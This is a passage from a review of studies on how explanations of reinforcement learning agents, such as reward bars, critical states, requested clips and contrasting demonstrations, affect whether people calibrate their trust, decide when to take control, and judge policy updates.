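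In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities, a different step toward a good choice. Participants judged one agent at a time, although Towers and colleagues later described the experiment as a choice between two agents. For each agent, participants had to say which of two things it put first, such as eating power pills or eating blue ghosts.

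The researchers explained each agent by splitting its expected reward into parts. An agent built this way learns a separate forecast Q_c for every kind of reward c, such as ghosts, pills and dying, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

A bar chart of the separate forecasts shows what the agent expects to gain from an action. The agent calculates its choice from these forecasts, so the bars, unlike the counterfactual images, cannot misrepresent the calculation.

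People who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities significantly better than people who saw only videos, both in a highway-driving game and in Ms. Pac-Man. Selecting the moments by importance helped less, and the improvement was significant only in Ms. Pac-Man. Combining the two helped when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one car had received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and selected moments judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and random moments and 26% or less for people with videos alone.

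Nobody in this study had to use the knowledge to choose an agent, and it may not have been enough for that. The bars show the reward an agent expects, but an agent can expect a large reward from chasing ghosts and still be bad at catching them. Even inferring an agent's strategy from its rewards takes knowledge of the game. The agent that weighted all the rewards equally concentrated on ordinary pills, which have the lowest reward per item, because the maze is full of them. The researchers had set the rewards themselves, yet they watched several full games and the agents' forecasts before they determined what each agent preferred. A participant who has just read the rules is unlikely to work out from an agent's priorities how many points it will score.

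People also did not notice how much the bars had helped them. In the driving game, the groups did not differ in confidence or satisfaction. In Ms. Pac-Man, the groups that saw bars, selected clips or both gave similar ratings, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for people who saw only random clips. But people with bars understood the agents much better than people with selected clips alone. People who can't tell whether they understand an agent may choose one too readily.

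### When confidence is a guide and when it isn't

Towers and colleagues measured this directly in their goal-guessing experiment, in which people did far better with a video than with a sentence. The four possible goals were eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. The four kinds of explanation were a video from the agent's training, a sentence about its next action, saliency maps, and a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer.

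Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers at that level of confidence and the number of answers used to calculate it. Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | All answers | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 80.0% of 5 | 31.2% of 32 | 48.9% of 92 | 55.9% of 213 | 60.3% of 58 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 56.2% of 16 | 30.6% of 72 | 32.6% of 132 | 36.9% of 149 | 35.5% of 31 |
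| Sentence | 28.7% | 55.6% of 9 | 28.6% of 42 | 28.7% of 129 | 29.7% of 172 | 20.8% of 48 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 21.4% of 14 | 16.9% of 83 | 25.2% of 115 | 23.8% of 143 | 24.4% of 45 |

With the video, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Leaving aside the lowest confidence level, which had only five answers, accuracy rose at every step, from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. With the sentence, the least confident answers were right most often and the most confident ones least often. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell with every rise in confidence, but this overstates the pattern, because accuracy was practically identical at the three middle levels and the two ends rest on 9 and 48 answers. When the levels are combined, people were right 33% of the time when unconfident, 29% when neutral and 28% when confident. It is safer to conclude that confidence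 after reading the sentence was uninformative about accuracy, and perhaps slightly misleading.

The difference probably arose because people could compare what happens in a video with each goal on the list. If the video fit two goals, a viewer could see that and feel less sure. People made mistakes most often where goals overlap. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers named power pills and ghosts, and only 41 named the right goal.

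A sentence such as "the agent moves left" fits any of the goals, so people have to guess the goal from their own idea of how Ms. Pac-Man is played. Of the 400 answers given after such a sentence, 144 named survival and 111 named eating dots, the two most ordinary ways to play. People were right 46.5% of the time when the agent's goal was to survive, and close to chance for the other three goals. The researchers suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was playing sensibly. Confidence based on that assumption depends on how natural it feels, which has nothing to do with the agent. After the sentence, right answers took longer than wrong ones (p = .029), perhaps because people who answered correctly stopped to imagine how the move could serve each goal.

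The reward forecast was the second most accurate of the four kinds of explanation, but people rated it lowest for ease and understanding. Most of its advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. For the other goals, they were close to chance.

Each participant answered only four questions for each kind of explanation, which the researchers acknowledge is little data, and they didn't check that people were still attentive. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. Participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had no reason to hold back a confident guess. These weaknesses probably lowered accuracy overall, but they can't easily explain why confidence was informative with one kind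 of explanation and useless with another, since the same 100 people used all four kinds.

The practical risk is greatest when people are both confident and wrong. People given the sentence were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and 159 of those 220 were wrong. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life as quickly as possible, people who saw its saliency map most often concluded that it was eating dots.

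## Showing a driving policy's critical decisions

People have to decide whether to use a self-driving car and, if they do, when to take the wheel. Huang and colleagues tried to prepare them for both decisions by showing what a policy does in the few situations where its choice of action matters most. The clips in "Choosing among Pac-Man agents" were selected on the same idea, but nobody there had to decide when to step in.

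### What makes a state critical

On an empty highway, it makes little difference whether a car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to one side. If the car ahead slams on its brakes, most actions end in a crash. Huang and colleagues call a situation like this a critical state. In their formula, a state s is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t.

Q is again the expected future reward, |A| is the number of possible actions, and t is a threshold the researchers choose. The left side is the expected reward the car would lose by acting at random instead of taking the best action. Here is an invented example with three actions.

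| | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right | Average | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9.4 | 10 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Stopped car ahead, free lanes on both sides | 9 | −9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

With a threshold of 3, only the state with the stopped car is critical. The Pac-Man formula, which subtracts the second-best value, would give that state 0 because it has two equally good ways out. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also lists a formula by Amir and Amir that subtracts the worst value, which would give the same state 18.

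The values are informative because they are the network's own forecasts, which can be wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' illustrations, a car's critical states include a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One person might refuse to ride in the car because there is no need to stop at an empty crosswalk. Another might accept the ride but watch for pedestrians who cross elsewhere, since the list included no such state.

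The method suits policies that act at random wherever the choice makes little difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which can make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ))].

H is entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. Low entropy alone can then be a sign of a critical state. The researchers found action values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as the way the simulator cuts off extreme actions.

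### Refusing a policy or taking the wheel

To judge a policy, a person compares its critical states with the ones she considers critical. Huang and colleagues describe three errors that could justify rejecting the policy. It may take the wrong action in a critical state, fail to treat a state as critical when it should, or treat a harmless state as critical, such as one in which the car brakes although the next car is far ahead.

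If she finds no obvious error and uses the car, the same examples tell her when to take over.

| Situation on the road | What she saw beforehand | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of action matters little | Anything | Let the car drive |
| The choice matters a great deal | The policy acting correctly in a similar state | Let the car drive |
| The choice matters a great deal | No similar state among the examples | Take control |

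Without the examples, she could not tell a dangerous situation that the car can handle from one that it can't. But the advice to take control works only if she notices what a handful of pictures leaves out and guesses correctly that the omission comes from the policy rather than from how the pictures were selected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this places a heavy burden on users, who also have to know the task well.

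### Pong players noticed wrong actions but not missing ones

The researchers first tested how people respond to each kind of error. They used Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and assembled the critical states by hand so that each set had at most one error. They divided the 72 participants into six groups. One group saw correct sets, and four saw sets with a missing critical state, a mildly unnecessary state, a clearly unnecessary state, or a wrong action. The sixth group saw no states and only read that the policy wins 95% of its games.

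People who saw a wrong action gave much lower ratings for their trust, their willingness to deploy the policy and its ability to manage without help than people who saw the correct set (p < .0001 for all three). Ratings did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing or an unnecessary one was present, even though the set with a missing state came from a policy that would probably miss balls coming from above.

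Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. People may also have overlooked the gap, because a paddle moving the wrong way is easier to notice than a missing picture. Either way, the method was weakest at revealing the error that matters most on the road, the policy's failure to learn that a situation is dangerous.

Participants also said whether they would take control in six situations, only two of which they considered critical. People who had seen a missing or unnecessary state chose to take control in those two more often than people who had seen the correct set, but this difference could easily be chance (p = .11). Even after seeing the policy act correctly in similar states, almost half chose to take control where they didn't need to. With about 12 people per group, the study could detect only large effects.

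### Two driving policies

For the main study, Huang and colleagues trained two neural networks to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. The better policy, trained for 10,000 rounds, crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one, trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed about once every 640, or 9% more often. These rates understate the difference in skill, because the car could steer but not brake and many crashes were unavoidable. The worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

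To choose the examples, software ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. It sorted these into ten groups of similar states and took the most critical state from each. The better policy's critical states all looked reasonable. The worse policy's critical states showed simpler traffic on average, and two of them were unnecessary.

Sixty people judged both policies. A third saw each policy's ten critical states, a third saw how it acted in randomly chosen states, and a third watched it drive for one minute. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to take control in nine situations. Seven of these were critical, including two that only the better policy could handle.

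Only people who had seen critical states took control significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one (p = .001). The effect of policy quality differed significantly among the three groups (F(2,777) = 5.30, p = .005).

The trust ratings showed a similar pattern but were less conclusive. People who had seen critical states rated the better policy higher on all five questions, while people who had seen random states rated the two policies about equally. The difference between the groups on the trust question was not significant, F(2,57) = 2.37, p = .1. People who had seen critical states did agree significantly more with the better policy's critical states (p = .01), so they had noticed the difference in quality.

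### Calibration, inflation or both

People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control of either policy, including the worse one. By the test in "Trust, reliance and how studies measure them", the critical states both improved resolution and raised reliance. Huang and colleagues also describe the result as more trust in the policies and better calibration.

The evidence for a general rise in reliance is stronger than the evidence for calibration. The test of the general rise compared people with one another, F(2,57) = 5.57, p = .006. The test of calibration has 777 degrees of freedom because it treats 840 answers (60 people, two policies, seven situations) as nearly independent. The analysis allowed for some people being readier to take control in general, but not for some people seeing a bigger difference between the policies than others did. Fourteen answers from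 one person provide less evidence than 14 answers from different people, so the true p-value for calibration is probably higher than .005.

Whether the rise in reliance did harm depends on how often people should have taken over. If the other groups were intervening needlessly, as many people did in Pong, then fewer takeovers were an improvement. A takeover also helps only if the person does better than the machine. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people used to operating robots supervised simulated robots in training and corrected them when they judged it necessary. They tended to step in when the robot had stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the task.

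But the worse driving policy failed in two of the seven situations, and in those two a fall in takeovers would be dangerous. Huang and colleagues tested all seven together, so their result shows that people formed a lower opinion of the worse policy, but not that they would take over where it would fail. In Lee and See's terms, this is evidence of resolution but not of specificity. The takeovers were also only answers on a questionnaire, so nobody had to drive and a wrong answer had no consequences.

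### A driving agent with one bad lane

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, tested specificity by planting a flaw in a simulated car. The car drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane a crude policy took over that could only speed up or only slow down.

They also defined when a takeover is worthwhile. In each takeover, the person drives for a fixed number of steps, h, at a cost, c, so she should step in only if her driving would raise the team's expected reward by more than c. This definition gives a correct number of takeovers, which the study by Huang and colleagues lacked, but a person can find that number only if she knows where the agent drives badly.

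Menkes and colleagues chose clips by how well they would teach the agent's policy to a learner. For each candidate set of clips, they trained a small program to imitate the agent from those clips alone. The set's score was

(1/|D|) Σ log P(a | s), summed over all states s and actions a in D,

where D is a set of other recordings of the agent and P is the probability that the imitator gave to the action the agent really took. They then searched for the sets with the highest scores by repeatedly recombining good ones.

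Each of the 160 participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and from each pair picked the scene where they would take over. In five pairs, the agent was about to drive badly in one of the scenes. People who had watched the high-scoring set chose better (p = .02).

Because everyone had to take over exactly once per pair, a general rise in trust could not have improved the scores. That makes the result cleaner evidence that people learned where to step in, though it can't show how often they would do so on a real drive. The study compared a good set of clips with a poor one, and no group watched ordinary driving, so we don't know whether the good clips work better than just watching the car.

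A pilot study showed that a vivid clip can distort people's judgement. Participants watched clips of an agent and then had to pick it out from several others. If the clips included a crash, people tended to pick an agent in a crash, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes.

### When the car leaves familiar roads

A policy's critical states come from the situations it normally encounters. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested what happens when those situations change. Their agent learned to reach a goal in a gridworld of four rooms, always starting in the same room. It usually succeeded from that room but usually failed when the researchers later started it in a different one.

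Participants watched ten clips of the agent and then saw it in the new room. They had to pick its real behaviour from three continuations. The two wrong ones came from hand-made policies, one of which always succeeded.

| Clips that people watched | Picked the real behaviour (guessing gives 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Random clips from the usual room | 4% |
| Critical states from the usual room | 14.6% |
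| Clips that began after an exploring program had moved the agent elsewhere | 36.4% |

People who saw critical states did far worse than chance. They had watched the agent succeed, and many probably picked the continuation in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, so true examples led them to overtrust it. The clips from elsewhere avoided this, but people who saw them still did only about as well as chance.

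Each of these groups had ten people. In a separate task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given state. They were right 63% to 69% of the time, with no significant difference among the three kinds of clip. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the rooms came up equally often, always answering "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time.

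*Explaining robot policies* (2021) combines the two approaches. Critical states helped people understand a policy faster when there were many possible states, and states that the robot would not reach by itself helped more when conditions changed. A cautious developer would need both, because the Amidar agent in "Game agents whose explanations raised trust" also played well until the board changed. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose critical states make no sense will fail in new conditions even if it performs well in training, but they did not test this.

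Users' opinions can also go out of date. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that hardware can wear out while people grow more confident through uneventful use, which a single-session study cannot detect. All the driving studies here had only one session. The paper recommends showing people a robot's limits in their first sessions, before they use it unsupervised. To judge whether a new version of the policy is better than the old one, people can compare the two directly, as described in "Judging whether an updated agent got better or worse".

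### Letting people ask for the clips they need

With critical states, software selects what people see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) instead lets people request clips. They use drop-down menus to describe how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind it, and ends in lane 4.

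The software turns the request into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing how things change over time. If S is the starting condition, C the condition that has to change and E the ending, the formula is

(S ∧ C) ∧ F¬C ∧ FG E.

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The software searches a library of recordings for passages that fit the request. The highway version allowed 30,000 different requests.

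Amitai and colleagues first checked that people without training in logic could use the menus. They analysed answers from 38 people, who matched requests to clips or descriptions by choosing from four options per question. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

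In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a planted fault. Whenever the car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, it switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. All the students first watched two clips of the fault and proposed a cause. To check it, eight then requested clips, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen for importance, much as critical states are. An answer earned 3 points for the exact trigger, 1 for a partly right one and 0 for an unrelated one. A first answer that listed the exact trigger among others earned 2.

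| | Requested clips (8 people) | Selected clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

People who requested clips improved, and four of the six who revised their first idea scored higher afterwards. But the final scores are weak evidence that requests work better. If the two systems were equally good and five of the 13 students were going to find the trigger anyway, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to requests about a third of the time. The fall in the other group is also partly due to the scoring, since students who had listed several causes had to settle on one. One of the researchers sat with every participant and asked them to think aloud, which may have made the students more thorough than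 a user working alone.

In the interviews, six of the eight students who requested clips had adjusted their confidence for good reason. Two became more confident after finding the trigger, and four became less confident because they had to revise their answer or realised they had not found the trigger. The other two either had no need to change or, according to the researchers, became more confident in a partly right answer through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The researchers' wording does not make clear how many of the two fell into each group, so this happened to at most two students.

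This mistake is easy to make when students request clips. Suppose a student suspects that the car goes wrong whenever it is above another car. She asks for such clips, sees the car lose control in some of them, and feels she was right. To discover that the lane matters, she has to ask for clips in which her explanation might fail. One participant who had confirmed the fault in lane 2 above another car did this by asking for clips of the car above others in any lane and then testing lane 2 by itself. This participant found the exact trigger, and their confidence rose from 5 to 6 out of 7.

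Four of the five students with selected clips also adjusted their confidence sensibly, so being able to request clips did not clearly make confidence better calibrated. Three of the four became less sure because the clips they needed never appeared. One complained, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". Amitai and colleagues advise caution about the confidence results because the sample was small and people differ a lot in confidence.

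*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. The team designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people were with the older display (0.85). In the team's earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task reasonably.

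## Judging whether an updated agent got better or worse

When developers replace an agent with a newer version, a person who has learned when to trust the old one has to decide how far that trust carries over. An update can improve some decisions and make others worse, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that people may defer to an updated system because they assume it is better. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes tests in which updates made the AI more accurate but people and AI performed worse together, because the new versions did not fit what people had learned about the old ones.

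The temptation may be stronger when the agent changes in response to the user's own corrections, because she has a reason to expect it to do better.

### Whether people expect updates to help

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, cite earlier research suggesting that people who know little about AI may expect a model to correct its errors and improve on its own. In their own experiments, people used an AI model's advice to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. The model's explanations changed halfway through, but the size of that change did not affect the quality or content of its recommendations. People noticed the change. Those who judged loans, a subject they knew something about, changed their trust ratings according to whether the new explanations fit their own ideas better or worse. Wang and Yin found no reliable change in how often people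 followed the advice.

Other users may not notice an update. *What Lies Beneath?* examined a face recognition system used to identify people in historical photographs. Its users had trouble noticing when the underlying model changed, and they developed conflicting theories about what was happening.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested whether people judge a system differently when they believe it has been updated. The researchers showed 107 people a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs, with output scripted to be correct for 80% of the images in each of three rounds. They told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. Being told this had no significant effect on how accurate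 people thought the system was (p = .676) or how much they trusted it. Overall, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who had redrawn the wrong boxes thought its accuracy had followed a worse trend than those who had only marked each result as right or wrong, perhaps because correcting an error makes it easier to remember.

The opposite happened when a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. People in every group thought it was improving, though its accuracy also stayed at 80%. Whether people are too optimistic or too pessimistic about an update therefore depends on the task, and a designer cannot assume either.

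### Five rounds of corrections

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) used real updates, some of which made the agent worse. The agent moved through a gridworld with balls, lava tiles and a goal. Each game ended when the agent reached the goal or after 70 steps. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step.

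Suppose an agent picks up two blue balls and a green one and reaches the goal in 25 steps. It scores 8 + 2 − 2.5 = 7.5. If it instead saves ten steps by crossing a lava tile and picks up a red ball on the way, it scores 8 + 2 − 3 − 2 − 1.5 = 3.5.

The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different weights for the balls and the lava. One might strongly avoid lava, for example, while another hardly avoided it at all. Corrections switched the agent to another of these policies, which is much faster than retraining it.

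In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play on one board, went back over the game, and entered the action she preferred wherever she disagreed. Software then compared the policies that it treated as neighbours of the current one. For each candidate policy π̃, it computed

Agree(π̃) = Σ 1[argmaxₐ π̃(a | sₜ) = aₚ], summed over all corrections so far,

where aₚ is the action the participant preferred in state sₜ. The bracket adds 1 if the candidate's favourite action in that state is the same one, and 0 otherwise. The candidate with the highest total became the proposed update.

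An update chosen this way can easily be worse. The corrections come from the few situations the participant saw, and a policy that matches those corrections may do badly elsewhere. The sum also gives every correction equal weight, so a detour that wastes one step counts as much as a walk into lava.

The four groups differed in how they learned about the update.

| Group | What people saw after each round | People analysed |
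|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message that the agent had been updated | 69 |
| Same board | Old and new policy side by side on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Old and new policy side by side on a board drawn at random from 18 | 76 |
| Contrasting board | Old and new policy side by side on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

People in the last three groups then accepted or rejected the update. The notice-only group got the new policy automatically. Before the comparisons, the researchers told participants that updates can make an agent worse. The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280, leaving out those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

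### People caught more of the harmful updates

Solomon and colleagues scored each choice in two ways. A choice was right locally if the person picked the policy that scored higher on the board she had corrected, and right in general if she picked the policy with the higher average score over all 18 boards.

People who saw the contrasting board made the right general choice significantly more often than those who saw the same board (p = .003), a random board (p < .0001) or only the notice (p < .0001). On the corrected board, the same-board group did best, though its lead over the contrasting-board group was smaller (p = .04). The groups differed most clearly when the researchers separated the updates that helped from those that did not.

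| | Same board | Contrasting board | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right local choice when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% | .004 |
| Right general choice when the update did not help | 42.0% | 72.7% | .0002 |

The test statistic for the second row is consistent only with a fairly small number of choices. It matches counts of 69 harmful updates in the same-board group, of which people rejected 29, and 77 in the contrasting-board group, of which they rejected 56. That is about one harmful update per person, so pooling several choices from some people probably did little to exaggerate the result.

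A person who flipped a coin would have rejected half of the harmful updates, more than the same-board group did, but also half of the good ones. In the notice-only group, 65% of updates raised the average score, so a person who accepted every update would have been right about two thirds of the time.

Some of the accepted updates had also helped on the board people were looking at. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board and 65% raised the average. At least 9% of updates must therefore have helped on the corrected board but not on average, which is at least a quarter of the 35% that did not help on average. If the other groups received similar updates, a same-board participant could judge everything on her screen correctly and still make the wrong general choice fairly often, because seeing the agent succeed on the familiar board gave her no reason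 to doubt it elsewhere.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this assumption from that of the local gains, because the people who saw no demonstration were the only group not asked whether to accept the update.

The contrasting board has its own weakness, because the board with the largest difference may favor one policy while the average favors the other. For example, an update might gain one point on each of 17 boards and lose eight on the last, where the new policy walks into lava. The average gain is half a point, but the participant sees only the board with the loss and will probably reject the update. That may be the right board to show someone who fears rare disasters, but it misleads someone who wants the highest average. Showing only the largest difference could also hide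 many small losses behind one large win, which may be why people who saw the contrasting board still accepted 27% of the harmful updates.

### Better agents and a little more delegation

People who saw the contrasting board also finished with better agents. Their final policies averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = .037) and 8.11 for the notice-only group (p < .0001). The gap with the notice-only group is partly due to the study design, since that group could not refuse a bad policy. According to the paper's discussion, the contrasting-board group beat the same-board group here too, but the results include no significant test for this.

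After the five rounds, each participant chose whether she or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that grew with the score. People who had seen the contrasting board chose the agent most often. They did so significantly more often than the random-board group (p = .02), but their differences from the same-board group (p = .068) and the notice-only group (p = .078) were not significant.

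These tests are one-sided. Two-sided tests would give p-values of roughly .04, .14 and .16, and a strict correction for three comparisons would leave none of the results significant, even one-sided. The evidence that contrasting demonstrations made people delegate more is therefore weak.

More delegation would not show that trust was better calibrated either. Participants rated the agent's skill compared with their own on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally good. The averages were 3.64 with the contrasting board, 3.13 with the same board and 3.09 with the notice alone. Most groups thought, on average, that they could play better than the agent, and Solomon and colleagues had deliberately made the game easy enough for people to spot the agent's mistakes. If the participants were right, they lost money by delegating, and the group that delegated most had the most overtrust. Checking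 this would require comparing each agent's score with what its trainer scored when playing, which the paper does not do.

The contrasting-board group shows a better sign of calibration. In that group, people who delegated had better agents than those who played themselves (p = .006), while the other groups showed no significant gap. Lee and See would call this resolution, because people relied more on better agents. But a significant gap in one group and none in the others does not prove that the groups differ, and the paper does not test that directly. Each person also made only one decision about one agent, after all the updates, so the results don't show whether people's trust rose after a good update and fell after a bad one, which is what calibration to updates would mean.

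The higher skill ratings are ambiguous in the same way. The contrasting-board group rated its agents half a point higher than the notice-only group did, and its agents were in fact better. Calibrated people would give higher ratings in this case, but so might people who had merely watched more dramatic demonstrations.

People did not find the contrasting board more satisfying. On a questionnaire about the demonstrations, the same-board group averaged 4.98, the contrasting-board group 4.90 and the random-board group 4.61, with no significant differences. The same-board group agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, p = .042), which makes sense, since only they saw the new policy play on the board they had corrected. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to understanding with the counterfactual images in "Choosing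 among Pac-Man agents". Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both the same board, so people can see what their corrections did, and a contrasting board, so they can see how the agent changed in general.

### Choosing what to show without a true score

To find the contrasting board, the software has to run both policies and score them by the same points that later decide which policy is better. Anyone who can do this for all 18 boards already knows which policy is better. As with the Pac-Man agents, the average scores might have helped people more than any demonstration, but no group received them.

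A demonstration can still show people something that an average leaves out, such as that the new policy has stopped avoiding lava. This matters when users have different priorities, but in the experiment the points were the same for everyone, so the extra information could not improve anyone's score. It would matter most in cases like a household robot whose owner has never written down what she wants, but then there is no true score to use in choosing the board.

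A few researchers had already looked for ways to pick contrasts without one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works on comparing policies. Critical states (see "Showing a driving policy's critical decisions") don't solve the problem, because software selects them for one policy at a time, and two versions may act alike in all of them.

Solomon and colleagues built on *I Don't Think So*, which used clips of Frogger agents disagreeing. Its software ranks the clips by the agents' own value estimates, so it needs no outside score. These estimates can be wrong, however. If one driving agent overtakes on the left and another on the right, each may rate the other's move as a blunder, even though both cars are in the same place a few seconds later. The software therefore compares where the two agents end up and ignores how strongly they disagreed at first.

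In the same paper's second experiment, contrast helped people much less than it had with Frogger. Forty-five people watched cars on a simulated highway and judged which of two cars had more of a certain trait, such as a preference for keeping its distance. They did significantly better with the disagreement clips for only one pair of cars (p = .014), and that was mostly luck, because the ordinary clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On a question about another pair, people did somewhat worse with the disagreement clips (p = .187). In those clips one car had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked careless about its distance from others. Disagreement clips helped people see which agent was better, but did not reliably help them recognize each agent's traits.

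Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, came closer to the problem of updates. They compared three versions of one robot, saved after 5, 7.4 and 12 million steps of training, that had learned to cross a crowd without touching anyone. The robot's actions were continuous quantities, so two versions almost never did exactly the same thing, and nearly every moment would have counted as a disagreement. The researchers measured the size of the difference instead:

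dₐ = Σᵢ [π₁(s)ᵢ − π₂(s)ᵢ]²,

the sum of squared differences between the components i of the two actions. A second measure compared where the two robots ended up. A search program then steered the simulated crowd, over many attempts, toward scenes in which both measures were high.

| | Ordinary scenes | Scenes found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the better of two versions (guessing gives 50%) | 54.2% | 95.0% |
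| Ranked all three versions correctly (guessing gives 16.7%) | 30% | 65% |
| Found the top two versions easy to tell apart | 35% | about 80% |

The last row covers people's own first and second choices, which were not always right. It suggests that watching ordinary behaviour helps least when both versions are good, as they usually are when a developer updates a working product. But the 40 participants did not know which version was newer, and the version with more training was always better. The experiment therefore shows that contrast helps people rank versions, but not whether they would notice that an update had made the robot worse.

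Two agents can also behave very differently and perform equally well. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simulated cars with identical rewards for the same length of time. Both cars in each pair merged into a lane of traffic almost perfectly, but over 1,000 episodes they chose different actions in the same situation between 1,843 and 2,910 times. Someone who saw a few of these differences after an update might wrongly conclude that the car had got better or worse.

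Gajcin and colleagues tried to separate differences in ability from differences in preference. Their software counts a disagreement as a matter of preference if both agents are confident in their choices, value the starting state about equally, and rate their own outcomes about equally after ten steps. If one agent rates its outcome much lower, the software attributes the disagreement to ability. In a comparison between a cautious car and one with a strong incentive to get ahead, 927 of 2,756 disagreements counted as preferences. No disagreements counted as preferences between cars with identical rewards, or between a competent car and a poorly trained one.

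This distinction fits Solomon and colleagues' experiment well, because the researchers trained their six policies to value different things. A policy was worse only under the point values the researchers chose, so a user who cared less about red balls might reasonably prefer it. But Gajcin and colleagues did not test their method with people, and it produces explanations that would mean little to a driver, such as that one car prefers states with "x smaller, y smaller, h smaller".

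### When contrast made explanations harder to use

An update notice that lists only the changes requires people to remember the old version. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested explanations of a similar form. Participants memorised a simple rule that a player called Alice used to move through a maze. They then read a decision tree describing an agent's policy and predicted the agent's next move. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the agent differed from Alice and otherwise stated that the agent would do the same as her.

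The contrastive trees never did significantly better than the complete trees. When the contrastive tree was large, people took longer with it than with the complete tree for the same policy, whether the complete tree was large or small. People took about the same time with both when the contrastive tree was small and the complete tree was large, which should have been the contrastive tree's best case. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any comparison.

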